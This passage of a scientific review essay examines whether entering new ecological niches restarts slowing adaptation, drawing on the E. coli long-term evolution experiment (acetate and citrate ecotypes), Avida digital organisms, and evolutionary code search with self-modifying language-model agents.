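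S was also the rarer type in the main comparison, making up about 15 to 20% of the population. Disabling a gene generally had larger effects, good or bad, in whichever type was in the minority. When S and L each grew alone, they had similar gains available. Some of S's advantage may therefore come from being rare rather than from being new to its niche. The two explanations overlap because rarity gives each S cell more of the acetate that L releases. A comparison in which both types were equally rare would help separate them.

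The method also covers only some beneficial mutations. Disabling genes has been an important route to adaptation in the LTEE, but bacteria can also improve by making a gene more active or changing what its product does. The researchers found a likely example in *spoT*, a gene that had mutated in both S and L. Disabling it helped the ancestor but harmed S and L, so the natural mutation probably altered the gene's function instead of destroying it. If acetate specialists depend more on such changes than glucose specialists do, the test could give the wrong result about which type has more room to improve.

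A more serious problem is that the gains did not predict which genes later mutated in S. The researchers looked for mutations in later clones and expected to find more of them in genes whose loss was beneficial. In S, however, genes whose loss helped growth on acetate were less likely to mutate than genes whose loss made no difference. We would expect the opposite if S had adapted mainly through these beneficial losses.

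The researchers may have missed a real excess of beneficial mutations. Ara-2 had a high mutation rate, so neutral mutations could have hidden the beneficial ones, and the researchers had only one sequenced S clone from each time point. But the possibility that they missed an excess is not evidence that adaptation sped up.

Gene activity fits better with the idea that S specialized in acetate. By generation 40,000, S had reduced the activity of genes whose loss helped it grow on acetate, compared with genes whose loss had no effect. L had done the same with genes whose loss helped it grow on glucose. A mutation in one regulatory gene can lower the activity of many others, so S may have gained some of these benefits without mutations in the genes themselves. These changes suggest that S became better at growing on acetate and L on glucose, but they don't show how fast.

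In other LTEE populations with normal mutation rates, genes whose loss helped the ancestor in the standard medium tended to mutate in the first 5,000 generations, while genes whose loss helped it on acetate tended to mutate between generations 5,000 and 20,000. Selection therefore seems to have favored growth on acetate in these populations too, once many of the first large improvements were over. Some of them had ecotypes, so this does not rule out an effect of niches. But a population can get better at using a by-product without splitting, since one lineage can improve on both foods.

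Genetic changes also made new mutations useful without any obvious change in food. For example, disabling *fadL* helped both S and L but not the ancestor, and disabling *trkH* or *ybbN* helped only S. All three genes mutated repeatedly across the LTEE. S and L grew in the same flasks for this comparison, so differences between them must come from their genes, including those that determine when and on what they grow. Some of the gains available to S may therefore come from its earlier mutations and have little to do with acetate.

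The test helps explain why the pair has lasted so long. In S and L, the researchers found few of the general improvements that eliminate ecotypes in the model by Good, Martis and Hallatschek. The effects of most beneficial mutations depended strongly on how common the two types were, and many of these mutations became harmful in other conditions. If large general improvements are rare, neither type can easily gain a large enough lead to eliminate the other.

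### Neighbours that also evolve

The niches of L and S changed as the two types evolved. In *Ecological and evolutionary dynamics of coexisting lineages during a long-term experiment with Escherichia coli* (2012), Le Gac and colleagues compared clones of both types from different points in the history of Ara-2. Both types kept changing in gene activity and in the foods they could use. The range of foods that L used increasingly overlapped with that of S, so L was encroaching on S's niche.

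Le Gac and colleagues also mixed clones from different generations and tested which could invade when rare. L clones could invade S clones from both earlier and later generations, while S clones could invade L clones from earlier generations but not from later ones. So if the S lineage had stopped evolving, it would probably have died out as L improved.

This pattern explains how S could keep adapting without a rising fitness curve. Suppose L becomes 5% better at using acetate and S improves by the same amount in response. S has adapted, and it would beat its predecessor in the presence of the new L. But its share of the population may not change, and its fitness against the distant ancestor may rise only slightly. S must keep adapting to survive its competition with L, but the invasion tests do not show whether it adapted faster than its parent lineage had.

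Even without established ecotypes, the benefit of a mutation can depend on the other strains in the population. In a 2026 preprint, *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues tested beneficial mutations from the early LTEE. In about 80% of the strain pairs, one strain's advantage over the other changed with how common each was. A mutant's advantage usually shrank as it became more common.

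This does not mean that 80% of the pairs could coexist, because a mutant whose advantage shrinks but stays positive still takes over.

Simple competition for food can produce the weaker effect. Suppose a mutant grows at 1.5 per hour and its ancestor at 1 per hour until the population has regrown a hundredfold. If the mutant is rare, the ancestor eats most of the food, which lasts about 4.6 hours, and the ratio of mutants to ancestors rises tenfold. If the mutant is common, the food lasts only about 3.1 hours, so the mutant has less time to benefit from its faster growth and the ratio rises only 4.6-fold.

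Whether researchers see this effect depends on how they measure fitness. The ratio changes much less per day when the mutant is common, but relative fitness, the ratio of the two growth rates, is 1.5 in both cases. The preprint also reports that advantages change substantially during the daily cycle, sometimes in opposite directions, so food running out early cannot explain everything.

In several combinations of strains, researchers could not predict the outcome of a competition from each strain's fitness against a common reference. This is a concern for all the LTEE fitness curves, which use one reference strain at a time. Lenski and colleagues got reasonably similar results whether they used the ancestor or an evolved strain as the reference, with a correlation of 0.82 across nine populations. They also cite hundreds of competitions within one population with no significant inconsistencies.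 A single reference may therefore be good enough to rank whole populations but still miss gains that matter only when coexisting types compete with each other.

### The missing fitness comparison

The LTEE provides no good evidence that the split made fitness relative to the ancestor rise faster. The evidence for renewed adaptation within the new niche is stronger but still tentative. S grew much faster on acetate than L soon after the split, and it had larger gains available when the two lived together. The sequence data firmly establish that mutations kept spreading within coexisting lineages, but they don't show that adaptation sped up.

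None of these studies compares the fitness curves of populations that split with those of populations that did not. Such a comparison would have to align the split populations by the time of their split and check whether each one then gained fitness faster than unsplit populations did at the same fitness. Matching them by fitness would allow for diminishing returns.

The existing data are poorly suited to testing whether the split sped up adaptation. Ara-2, the best-studied case, is missing from the precise measurements between generations 40,000 and 60,000 because it was one of the populations that stopped forming colonies researchers could count reliably. At most three of the twelve populations never split, which leaves few for comparison, and some populations gain fitness faster because their DNA repair is damaged.

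The small number of populations also limits what a comparison could detect. In the nine that Lenski and colleagues measured, gains over those 20,000 generations averaged 5.1%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If six of the nine had split and three had not, the average gains of the two groups would need to differ by about 2.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A split that increased gains by a quarter would probably go undetected.

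*The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations*, a 2026 preprint listed by the LTEE, compared Ara-2 with the population Ara+2. After about 2,000 generations, chance began to affect the survival of lineages 1.5 to 5 times as strongly in Ara-2 as in Ara+2. As a result, a mutation with the same benefit was only about half as likely to become established in Ara-2. If Ara-2 adapted more slowly than Ara+2, this could be the reason, even if the niche of S had increased the gains available.

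Researchers could avoid many of these problems by working within one population. They would have S clones from successive generations, and clones from before the split, compete with their immediate predecessors, with the same L clone present in every competition. Repeating the test with L clones from each period would show how much of the gain S needed just to keep up with L.

The fitness data also show a late acceleration in Ara+4, which gained only 0.9% between generations 40,000 and 50,000, then 5.2% over the next 10,000. Lenski and colleagues suspected that its mutation rate had risen, but their tests found no sign of this. Measurement error and one or two unusually beneficial mutations may each explain some of the difference. Good and colleagues' sequences cover the same period, so researchers could check whether a new lineage established itself just before fitness rose.

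## Growth on citrate: what happened when a lineage entered an unused niche

The acetate niche in Ara-2 was small because it was supplied by other cells' waste. Another LTEE population, Ara-3, entered a much larger niche by growing on citrate, which had been in the flask since the first day. The medium of all twelve populations contains 1,700 micromoles of citrate per litre and only 139 of glucose. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate holds about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose.

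The medium contains so much citrate because of a historical accident. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces the recipe to Bernard Davis, who added citrate in the 1940s because it helped penicillin kill growing bacteria. Later researchers kept the recipe, although it contains far more citrate than *E. coli* needs for taking up iron. *E. coli* can break citrate down inside the cell, but it normally cannot bring citrate in when oxygen is present. It has a gene for a citrate transporter, *citT*, but does not express it in those conditions. Blount found only one earlier report of an *E. coli* mutant that had spontaneously begun to grow on citrate in oxygen.

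In January 2003, the researcher doing the daily transfer noticed that the Ara-3 flask was much cloudier than the others. A cloudy flask had always meant contamination, so the team discarded the culture and restarted it from the frozen sample of generation 33,000. Within three weeks it turned cloudy again. This time the team found that the cells were the experiment's own *E. coli* and could grow with citrate as their only food.

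### Replaying the long wait

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) asked why citrate use had taken so long to evolve. If it required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, frozen cells from every period should be equally likely to evolve it. If it depended on earlier mutations, cells from later periods should evolve it more often.

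Blount ran three sets of replays from frozen samples. In all three, citrate users evolved much more often from later generations, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that, of 270 clones, 13 produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. All 13 clones came from generation 20,000 or later.

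None of the 8.4 trillion ancestral cells tested yielded a citrate user, so the ancestor's mutation rate to citrate use has an upper limit of about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. At a higher rate, that many cells would have had at least a 95% chance of including a mutant. At the limit, an LTEE flask of unchanged ancestors would produce, on average, fewer than one citrate user in 30,000 generations. Any that did appear would probably be lost by chance while still rare.

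By generation 20,000, Ara-3 contained three coexisting lineages. In the replays, citrate use evolved again in 8 of 37 clones from the lineage that had evolved it in the main experiment, compared with 4 of 152 clones from the other two lineages. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve, one before the three lineages separated and another later, in the lineage that went on to use citrate.

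Such enabling mutations could have made the final mutation more frequent or made its effect more useful. To find out which, the researchers gave cells many copies of a *citT* gene that works when oxygen is present. With these copies, a clone from the successful lineage grew quickly on citrate, but the ancestor and clones from the other two lineages grew poorly and erratically. The earlier mutations had therefore improved how well a cell could use citrate once it had access to it. The researchers could not rule out that some mutation had also made the DNA more prone to rearrangement, but the replays gave no sign that one particular rearrangement had become easier. The 19 mutants they examined had switched on *citT* in many ways, including duplications with different boundaries and insertions of mobile DNA.

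Researchers later identified a probable enabling mutation in the gene for citrate synthase, an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. The mutation improved growth on acetate that other cells had released. In *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) explain that this adaptation to acetate seems to have made access to citrate slightly beneficial, whereas before it had been harmful.

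The general slowdown of adaptation also helped. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the innovation depended on the lineage keeping its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided. Early in the LTEE, a weak citrate user would have had to compete with lineages whose mutations gave them much larger advantages on glucose. By generation 31,000 such mutations had become rare, so a weak citrate user could persist. In this case, long adaptation to the old niche made it easier to enter a new one, contrary to the view that adapted lineages lose this ability.

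However, only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, note that the other eleven had not done so after 70,000 generations, or about three decades of daily transfers. An unused resource can therefore be available for tens of thousands of generations without speeding up adaptation, even when it is much more plentiful than the one in use.

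### A first step worth 1%

The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that contained *citT*, placing one copy of the gene next to the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that starts the reading of a gene, and the *rnk* promoter works when oxygen is present.

Blount and colleagues tested the explanation by linking genes for light production to the relevant promoters. With the original *citT* promoter, cells growing in oxygen produced no light above background. With the new arrangement, the evolved strains produced weak bursts of light. They also isolated 13 of a citrate user's descendants that could no longer grow on citrate, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

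They then inserted a single copy of the new arrangement into a clone from generation 32,000 that could not use citrate. After the glucose ran out, the altered cells took more than 60 hours to begin growing on citrate, and then grew only briefly and erratically. Transfers in the LTEE are 24 hours apart, yet the altered cells were 1.0% fitter than their parent under that daily cycle. Access to citrate must therefore have helped them slightly, even without visible growth on it.

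By comparison, the ratio of the first wrinkly spreaders to their ancestor in still broth rose by at least 32% per generation while they were rare. A citrate user with a 1% advantage that started as one of the five million cells in a freshly diluted flask would need about 2,200 generations to make up half the population.

### More copies and more cells

Further mutations soon made the lineage much better at using citrate. The earliest sequenced citrate user, from generation 31,500, had two copies of the duplicated segment, and by generation 33,000 some genomes had as many as nine. More copies of *citT* behind the new promoter should produce more of the transporter. These extra copies were enough to explain the rise of the citrate users. When Blount and colleagues put many copies of the *rnk*–*citT* arrangement into a clone that could not use citrate, the clone grew about as well on citrate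 as an evolved citrate user from generation 33,000.

The contamination checks of April 2003 suggest how large the citrate users' advantage had become. According to Blount, none of the colonies tested from 8 April grew on citrate, but 70 to 97% of those from the following days did. Even if citrate users had already made up 10% of the population on 8 April and the small sample had missed them, their ratio to the other cells would have risen from 1:9 to at least 7:3 in a day, a 21-fold increase. An advantage of 1% raises that ratio by only about 5% a day. This estimate is rough because the checks were not designed to measure fitness, but the advantage was clearly far above 1% by then.

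Turner and colleagues found that the population's final density also rose, from about 50 million cells per millilitre for the ancestor to 200 million for citrate users. The increase was only fourfold, although the citrate contains twelve times as much carbon as the glucose. The transporter may be part of the reason. For each six-carbon citrate molecule it brings in, it sends out a four-carbon acid, so the cell keeps only two carbons unless it recovers the acid.

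A larger population also produces more mutations. By generation 36,000, DNA repair in the citrate users was defective, which made their mutation rate much higher. Both changes could speed up adaptation even if each mutation brought no larger gain in the new niche, so a faster pace after generation 33,000 would have several possible causes.

### Fitness before and after entry

In a standard competition, a strong citrate user can gain a large advantage simply because it keeps growing after the glucose is gone.

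Suppose a citrate user and a non-user start in equal numbers and grow equally fast on glucose, each increasing a hundredfold to 25 million cells per millilitre. The user then grows on citrate until the total reaches 200 million. It has increased 700-fold, which gives a relative fitness of

w = ln 700 ÷ ln 100 ≈ 1.42

That is close to the LTEE's average gain over its first 10,000 generations, but entering the citrate niche could produce a gain of that size within about 2,000 generations, mostly towards the end. The true figure may differ because the example ignores the citrate users' slower start on glucose and any food they release for the non-users. The example also measures only the benefit of entering the niche, not renewed adaptation within it.

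The 2020 experiment by Blount and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a new niche restarts slowed adaptation. They used three citrate-using clones from generation 33,000 to start 12 populations in a medium with citrate but no glucose. Another 12 populations stayed in the usual medium as controls. Both sets evolved for 2,500 generations.

The founders grew so slowly on citrate alone that the researchers waited 72 hours before the first transfer and 48 hours before each of the next seven. After that, the populations could keep up with daily transfers. By the end, all 12 citrate-only populations grew better on citrate, and they started growing sooner after a transfer. Their growth on glucose hardly changed.

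The competition experiments gave much less clear results. In the citrate-only medium, 8 of the 12 populations that had evolved there had higher average fitness than their founders, but the measurements varied so much that only two cases were convincing. Two of the clones tested were substantially less fit than their ancestors in the medium where they had evolved. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* suggests that interactions between types may explain part of this. If a population contains specialists that live on dead cells or by-products, a clone taken from it may do badly without the rest of the population.

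A clone from one population had lost the extra copies of *citT* and could not grow on citrate, the only food the researchers supplied. It may have belonged to a rare lineage that lived on what other cells released, or it may have lost the copies shortly before the researchers isolated it.

The genetic changes suggest stronger selection in the new niche. Clones from the citrate-only populations averaged 19.5 new mutations, compared with 13.7 in the controls. Mutations that probably had no effect on fitness were about equally common in both sets, so a higher overall mutation rate does not easily explain the difference. But more than half the mutations in the citrate-only clones were insertions of mobile DNA, which can become more active under stress.

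The researchers also found that several clones had extra copies of *maeA*, a gene for an enzyme that helps process the products of citrate. When they added a strongly active copy of the gene to two of the founding clones, fitness in the citrate-only medium rose by about 28%. By comparison, the slowing fitness gains in the other LTEE populations imply that beneficial mutations at that stage typically added less than 1%.

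Natural mutations probably did not give the full 28%, because the bacteria increased *maeA* activity by duplicating long stretches of DNA, which take extra resources to copy and express. In one clone, the amplified region made up more than 15% of the genome. After 2,500 generations, only 3 of the 12 citrate-using clones sequenced from the citrate-only populations had extra copies of *maeA*, even though increasing its activity could give a large gain.

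The controls lived in the same medium as Ara-3, with both glucose and citrate. After 2,500 generations, only two of the 12 looked slightly fitter than their founders. The LTEE's first 2,000 generations brought a gain of about 26%. A burst of that size would probably have been visible despite the variation, but the controls do not rule out a smaller acceleration. The largest gains may have come before generation 33,000, as the copies of *citT* multiplied.

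The evidence for renewed adaptation on citrate is suggestive. The citrate users gained greatly from entering the niche, and those grown on citrate alone still had room for large improvements. But the researchers measured competitive fitness only at the end of the 2,500 generations and did not compare the result with the lineage's rate of improvement before it used citrate.

### Costs that lasted

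Growth on citrate came with a high death rate. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports tests in which the researchers stained cells with dyes that distinguish the living from the dead, 24 hours after transfer to fresh medium:

| Clone | Dead cells with glucose and citrate | Dead cells with citrate only |
|---|---|---|
| LTEE ancestor | 10.7% | Cannot grow |
| Citrate user, generation 33,000 | 29.6% | 33.1% |
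| Citrate user, generation 50,000 | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| Descendant of the generation-33,000 clone after 2,500 generations on citrate only | 25.3% | 53.0% |
| Descendant of the generation-33,000 clone after 2,500 generations on both foods | 12.4% | 51.6% |

Each row represents one clone, and the last figure comes from a single culture, so the table cannot show whether death rates rose over time. It does show that evolution had not reliably solved the problem of high death rates. In Ara-3, a citrate user from generation 50,000 still had almost four times the ancestor's share of dead cells. One of the descendants had a low death rate when both foods were present, which suggests that high death rates can be avoided.

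Citrate use could still have been an advantage overall despite the high mortality, if the extra growth more than made up for the deaths. But the new transporter brought citrate into a metabolism that had evolved without this supply, and gene activity in clones evolved on citrate alone also showed signs of stress. Blount and colleagues conclude that a lineage can succeed in a new niche and remain poorly suited to it for thousands of generations.

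Citrate users were also at a disadvantage in competing for glucose. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that citrate users initially took longer than non-users to start growing after each transfer. The non-users could therefore get more of the glucose, which helped them persist.

### New foods for the older type

The citrate users came to dominate Ara-3 but did not eliminate the older type, which could not use citrate. The remaining non-users belonged to one of the other two lineages, which had separated from the citrate users' lineage more than 10,000 generations before citrate use evolved.

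The transporter exchanges citrate for other molecules, which gave the non-users new food. Turner and colleagues predicted that citrate users would release three four-carbon acids (succinate, fumarate and malate) and confirmed this by sampling the medium through the daily cycle. The ancestor could barely grow on these acids, and the non-user clones they tested from generation 33,000 could not grow on them at all, but later non-users evolved to do so.

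To measure the benefit, Turner and colleagues let non-users from successive generations compete with a non-user from generation 30,000, both with and without citrate users in the flask. The later non-users had become worse at competing for glucose, and their fitness fell when no citrate users were present. A standard competition without citrate users would therefore have made the lineage appear to be deteriorating when it was adapting to living with them.

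The citrate users also evolved to use the acids they released, so the two types competed for these acids as well as for glucose. Turner and colleagues describe this as a change from one limiting resource, glucose, to at least five: glucose, citrate, succinate, fumarate and malate. The starting count of one is a simplification, since adaptation to acetate had helped prepare the lineage for citrate. The final count could be too low because they tested only for the acids they expected. Even so, one lineage's entry into a niche had created new ecological opportunities for another.

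### An extinction that did not repeat

The citrate users and non-users coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, but the non-users disappeared between generations 43,500 and 44,000. Until then they had made up at least 1% of the population, or many thousands of cells even after the daily dilution, so ordinary chance fluctuations are very unlikely to have eliminated them.

Turner and colleagues suspected that the citrate users had evolved a decisive advantage. If so, mutants with that advantage should already have been common in the last sample before the non-users went extinct, because beneficial mutations take hundreds of generations or more to spread. The researchers restarted 20 populations from that sample and 20 from generation 40,000, and let each evolve for 500 generations. The non-users survived in all 40. They also survived in a population restarted from generation 43,000 that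 evolved for 2,500 generations.

If the extinction had more than about a 14% chance of recurring from the last sample, at least one of those 20 replays would probably have repeated it. The replays therefore show that extinction was not nearly inevitable by then, but they cannot exclude a small risk from competition.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether the niche had closed. They added a non-user from generation 43,000 to cultures of citrate users from before and after the extinction, at about 3,000 cells per millilitre. Within seven days it had increased to roughly four million per millilitre. When it started at 30 million, it declined to the same level. So the non-user still had an advantage when rare, and could settle at around 2% of the population.

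The researchers concluded that an accidental disturbance in the experiment had probably eliminated the non-users. Their niche remained available. Reintroduced non-users could establish themselves even among citrate users from generation 50,000, whose lineage had already had 6,000 generations to fill that niche.

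## Niches in evolving software

Computer programs have none of the cell chemistry that allows growth on citrate, but they can copy themselves, mutate and compete for limited resources. If niches affect their evolution in similar ways, those effects do not depend on how cells work.

### Programs that earn processing time

Avida is a virtual world of self-copying programs. Each program is a sequence of simple instructions, and copying errors produce mutants. New copies overwrite existing programs, so a program has to reproduce before another takes its place. Avida gives extra processing time to programs that perform logic functions on numbers they receive, which lets them run and reproduce faster.

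In early experiments, a program received the same reward for a function however many other programs performed it. One generalist that performed every function usually came to dominate the population. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) instead linked each of nine functions to its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate and was used up as programs performed the function. The more programs relied on a function, the less each received for it (negative frequency dependence), so a function that no program performed was an open niche.

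Each population had 3,000 programs, all descended from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no functions. All programs drew on the same well-mixed resources. Chow and colleagues varied the resource inflow over six orders of magnitude, with 25 populations at each rate. Population size stayed constant, which avoided a complication in the compost experiment with *P. fluorescens*, where richer environments produced more mutants because they held more individuals.

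The number of distinct types peaked at intermediate inflow. When resources were scarce, the rewards were too small to offset the burden of performing the functions. When resources were very abundant, programs barely depleted them, so rare types lost their advantage and the fastest-copying specialist took over. Kassen and colleagues had found a similar peak in *P. fluorescens*. But in the simulations in *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, the number of types kept rising as inflow fell, so the decline in poor environments may depend on the details of the model.

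The types could invade when rare and coexisted stably if no further mutations arose. Most types used several of the nine resources, so no population ended up with more than six types. The number of types rose and then levelled off, but evolution continued. Occasionally a new type displaced two older ones, after which the number often recovered.

Each lineage also kept accumulating genetic changes at a fairly constant rate, but as in the LTEE, this does not show that fitness rose faster after a split. The ancestor was new to all nine functions, so the populations split before their adaptation had slowed.

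### How a niche can make a harmful mutation useful

Walker (2012), in *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, tested whether niches also help complex functions evolve. EQU, the function tested, compares two numbers bit by bit and takes at least 19 coordinated instructions. It evolved in 167 of 200 populations with limited resources and in 67 of 200 with unlimited resources. Walker published part of this work with Charles Ofria, one of Chow's co-authors.

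Walker's reward system suggests why. Performing a function multiplies a program's running speed by

2^(V × A)

where V is the function's difficulty, from 1 to 5, and A is the amount of resource the program obtains, up to 1. With unlimited resources, A is always 1. Suppose a mutation lets a program perform EQU (V = 5) but destroys its ability to perform two simpler functions, AND (V = 2) and NOR (V = 4). With unlimited resources, the program gains a factor of 32 and loses a factor of 4 × 16 = 64, so it runs at half its former speed and selection removes it.

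Suppose competitors have depleted the resources for AND and NOR until A is only 0.1 for each, while the resource for EQU is untouched. The mutant still gains a factor of 32 but loses a factor of only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, so it runs about 21 times as fast as its parent. The open niche turns a harmful mutation into a very useful one. Walker found strong evidence that these less harmful trade-offs helped EQU evolve.

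Limited resources also led populations to evolve genotypes in which mutations were more likely to produce EQU. In another test, Walker stopped rewarding EQU and replaced every mutation that produced it. Such mutations still arose about eight times as often at an inflow of 100 units as with unlimited resources.

But EQU evolved more often in a less diverse environment. Diversity was highest at an inflow of 10, where about 70% of populations evolved EQU, compared with about 85% at an inflow of 100. The typical program performed only two functions at the lower inflow and six at the higher one. When Walker rewarded programs for at most three functions, the number of populations that evolved EQU at an inflow of 100 fell from 167 to 131, close to the 122 at an inflow of 10. EQU evolves from simpler functions, so narrow specialists probably lacked the ones they needed. This supports the view that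 specialisation can limit later opportunities to adapt.

### Search methods that protect niches

Engineers also use evolution to search for good designs. A search that always modifies the best candidate can get stuck on one peak of a rugged fitness landscape. *TurboEvolve* (2026) traces one remedy, fitness sharing, to 1987. Fitness sharing lowers the score of candidates that resemble many others, much as Chow and colleagues lowered the reward for popular functions.

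Quality-diversity methods look for the best candidate of each kind instead of one overall winner. A well-known example, MAP-Elites, dates from 2015. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a version for programs, which sorts them into a grid by length and by how much they differ from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program scores higher than the current occupant. A mediocre short program can therefore survive beside an excellent long one. The system also divides the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs.

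Progress in one cell threatens the occupant of another only if a descendant of the improved program moves into the occupant's cell. Ecotypes in the model by Good, Martis and Hallatschek lack this protection.

A fixed grid of niches eventually fills up. In 2019, POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) instead generated new environments together with agents that could solve them, so the number of niches could grow.

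Since MAP-Elites and POET, language models have taken over much of the work of writing variations. A model proposes changes to a program, a computer runs and scores the results, and good programs become starting points for further changes. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) credits FunSearch (2024) with establishing this method. The new systems still use older ideas. *CUCo* (2026), for example, combines islands with a MAP-Elites archive to keep its search from settling on one design too early.

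Language models may need this help more than random mutation does. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models change small programs 300 times in a row and kept every valid result, so selection played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program did not converge to a comparable degree.

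The programs used a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, and models may introduce more variation into larger programs. Still, a lineage can't benefit from an empty niche that its mutations never reach, as with the eleven LTEE populations that never evolved the ability to grow on citrate.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied evolutionary search to coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit software. Each agent modifies its own code, including its tools and how it works through a problem, while the language model stays fixed. The researchers score the modified agent on programming problems and archive it if it can still edit code, however low its score.

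An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

where p is the share of problems it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the search is more than twice as likely to pick it.

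This rule favours neglected lineages but does not give them their own niches, because all the agents work on the same problems. The archive is more like what the LTEE's freezer would be if researchers kept thawing old samples and letting them evolve again.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared several versions of the search after 80 rounds of modification. They used two sets of problems: SWE-bench, which requires changes to existing Python software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

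| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Any archived agent can become a parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the highest-scoring agent becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did very badly, but it is a poor model of a population with one niche. It keeps the newest agent even if that agent is worse than its parent, which natural selection would tend to prevent. The version that always modifies the best agent is a fairer comparison. It achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on both sets of problems, so choosing more varied parents accounts for roughly the remaining third.

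Even that estimate is uncertain, because the Polyglot difference is four problems out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, but the other versions' results may vary more.

The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. Without the archive, a search that modified only the current best agent would have abandoned both. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

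In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves, and ran each version five times. The median score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers was 0.710 with an archive and 0.0 without one. The median score for designing reward functions to train a simulated robot was 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without one.

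The starting agent scored zero on the papers because its answers were in the wrong format. A median of zero means at least three of the five runs without an archive ended no better than they began. The archive therefore seems to have helped lineages get past an early obstacle rather than restart progress that had slowed after long improvement.

### A higher plateau or a later one

None of these comparisons shows whether the archive prevented a plateau or only delayed it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether performance would keep improving in a longer run. One SWE-bench run with the archive took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A run that kept only the latest agent cost about $10,000, so it could have run about twice as long for the same money.

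To settle the question, researchers would have to continue the searches with and without the archive until neither improved. If both levelled off at the same score, the archive would only have changed how quickly they reached it, but if the search with the archive levelled off higher, diversity would have raised the limit. Even then, no agent could solve more than 100% of the problems in a benchmark.

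Elaborate evolutionary systems may not outperform simpler methods at equal cost. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared such systems with two simple methods. One samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other gives the model some earlier programs that ran successfully and prompts it for new ones. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary system.

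*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* disputes how strong these baselines are. It reports that they do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two leading evolutionary systems, in any area tested, and that they do worse in three. But it also claims competitive results for its own simple method, so the case for elaborate evolutionary systems remains weak.

*Simple Baselines* also found that changing the search space, the set of programs a search can consider, improved results by raising the best performance a search could reach. Simple and elaborate methods then found similarly good solutions. This resembles the claim that new niches renew adaptation, except that people supplied the new opportunities. It also suggests that opening new possibilities matters more than preserving variety among the old ones.

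### Adapted agents on unfamiliar tasks

So far, agents that evolved on one kind of task have not done badly on another, which counts against the idea that adaptation closes off other ways of life. The best agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the full Polyglot set, almost as much as the 30.7% solved by the agent that evolved on Polyglot, and about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, only slightly more than the starting agent's 20.0%. Better tools for editing files help with many tasks, whereas a bacterial enzyme may help with only one food.

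These scores measure how well an agent does on arrival but not how fast it then improves. *Hyperagents* comes closer to measuring renewed adaptation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze each agent's self-modification procedure and measured how much it could improve the task-solving part in 50 rounds.

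With the original procedure, the median gain was zero. Procedures that had evolved on the other tasks produced substantial gains, and a further test showed that nearly all of the benefit came from these procedures rather than from the transferred task-solving skills. Evolution on old tasks had thus sped up improvement on a new one, the opposite of what Buckling and colleagues' adapted *P. fluorescens* lines would suggest.

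However, the comparison was with an unevolved agent, not with the same lineage's rate of improvement just before the move, so it does not show that the new task restarted progress that had slowed. The researchers also chose the new task and moved the agents to it, as experimenters did when they transferred LTEE bacteria to a different nutrient.

### Niches that designers control

In all these systems, designers decide what counts as a niche. Chow and colleagues chose the nine functions and how much each resource could supply. The cells of a MAP-Elites grid separate programs by features such as length, which need not correspond to different ways of obtaining resources. In the main experiments, self-modifying agents could not change the benchmarks or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, as POET did with its environments,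 but have not yet tested this.

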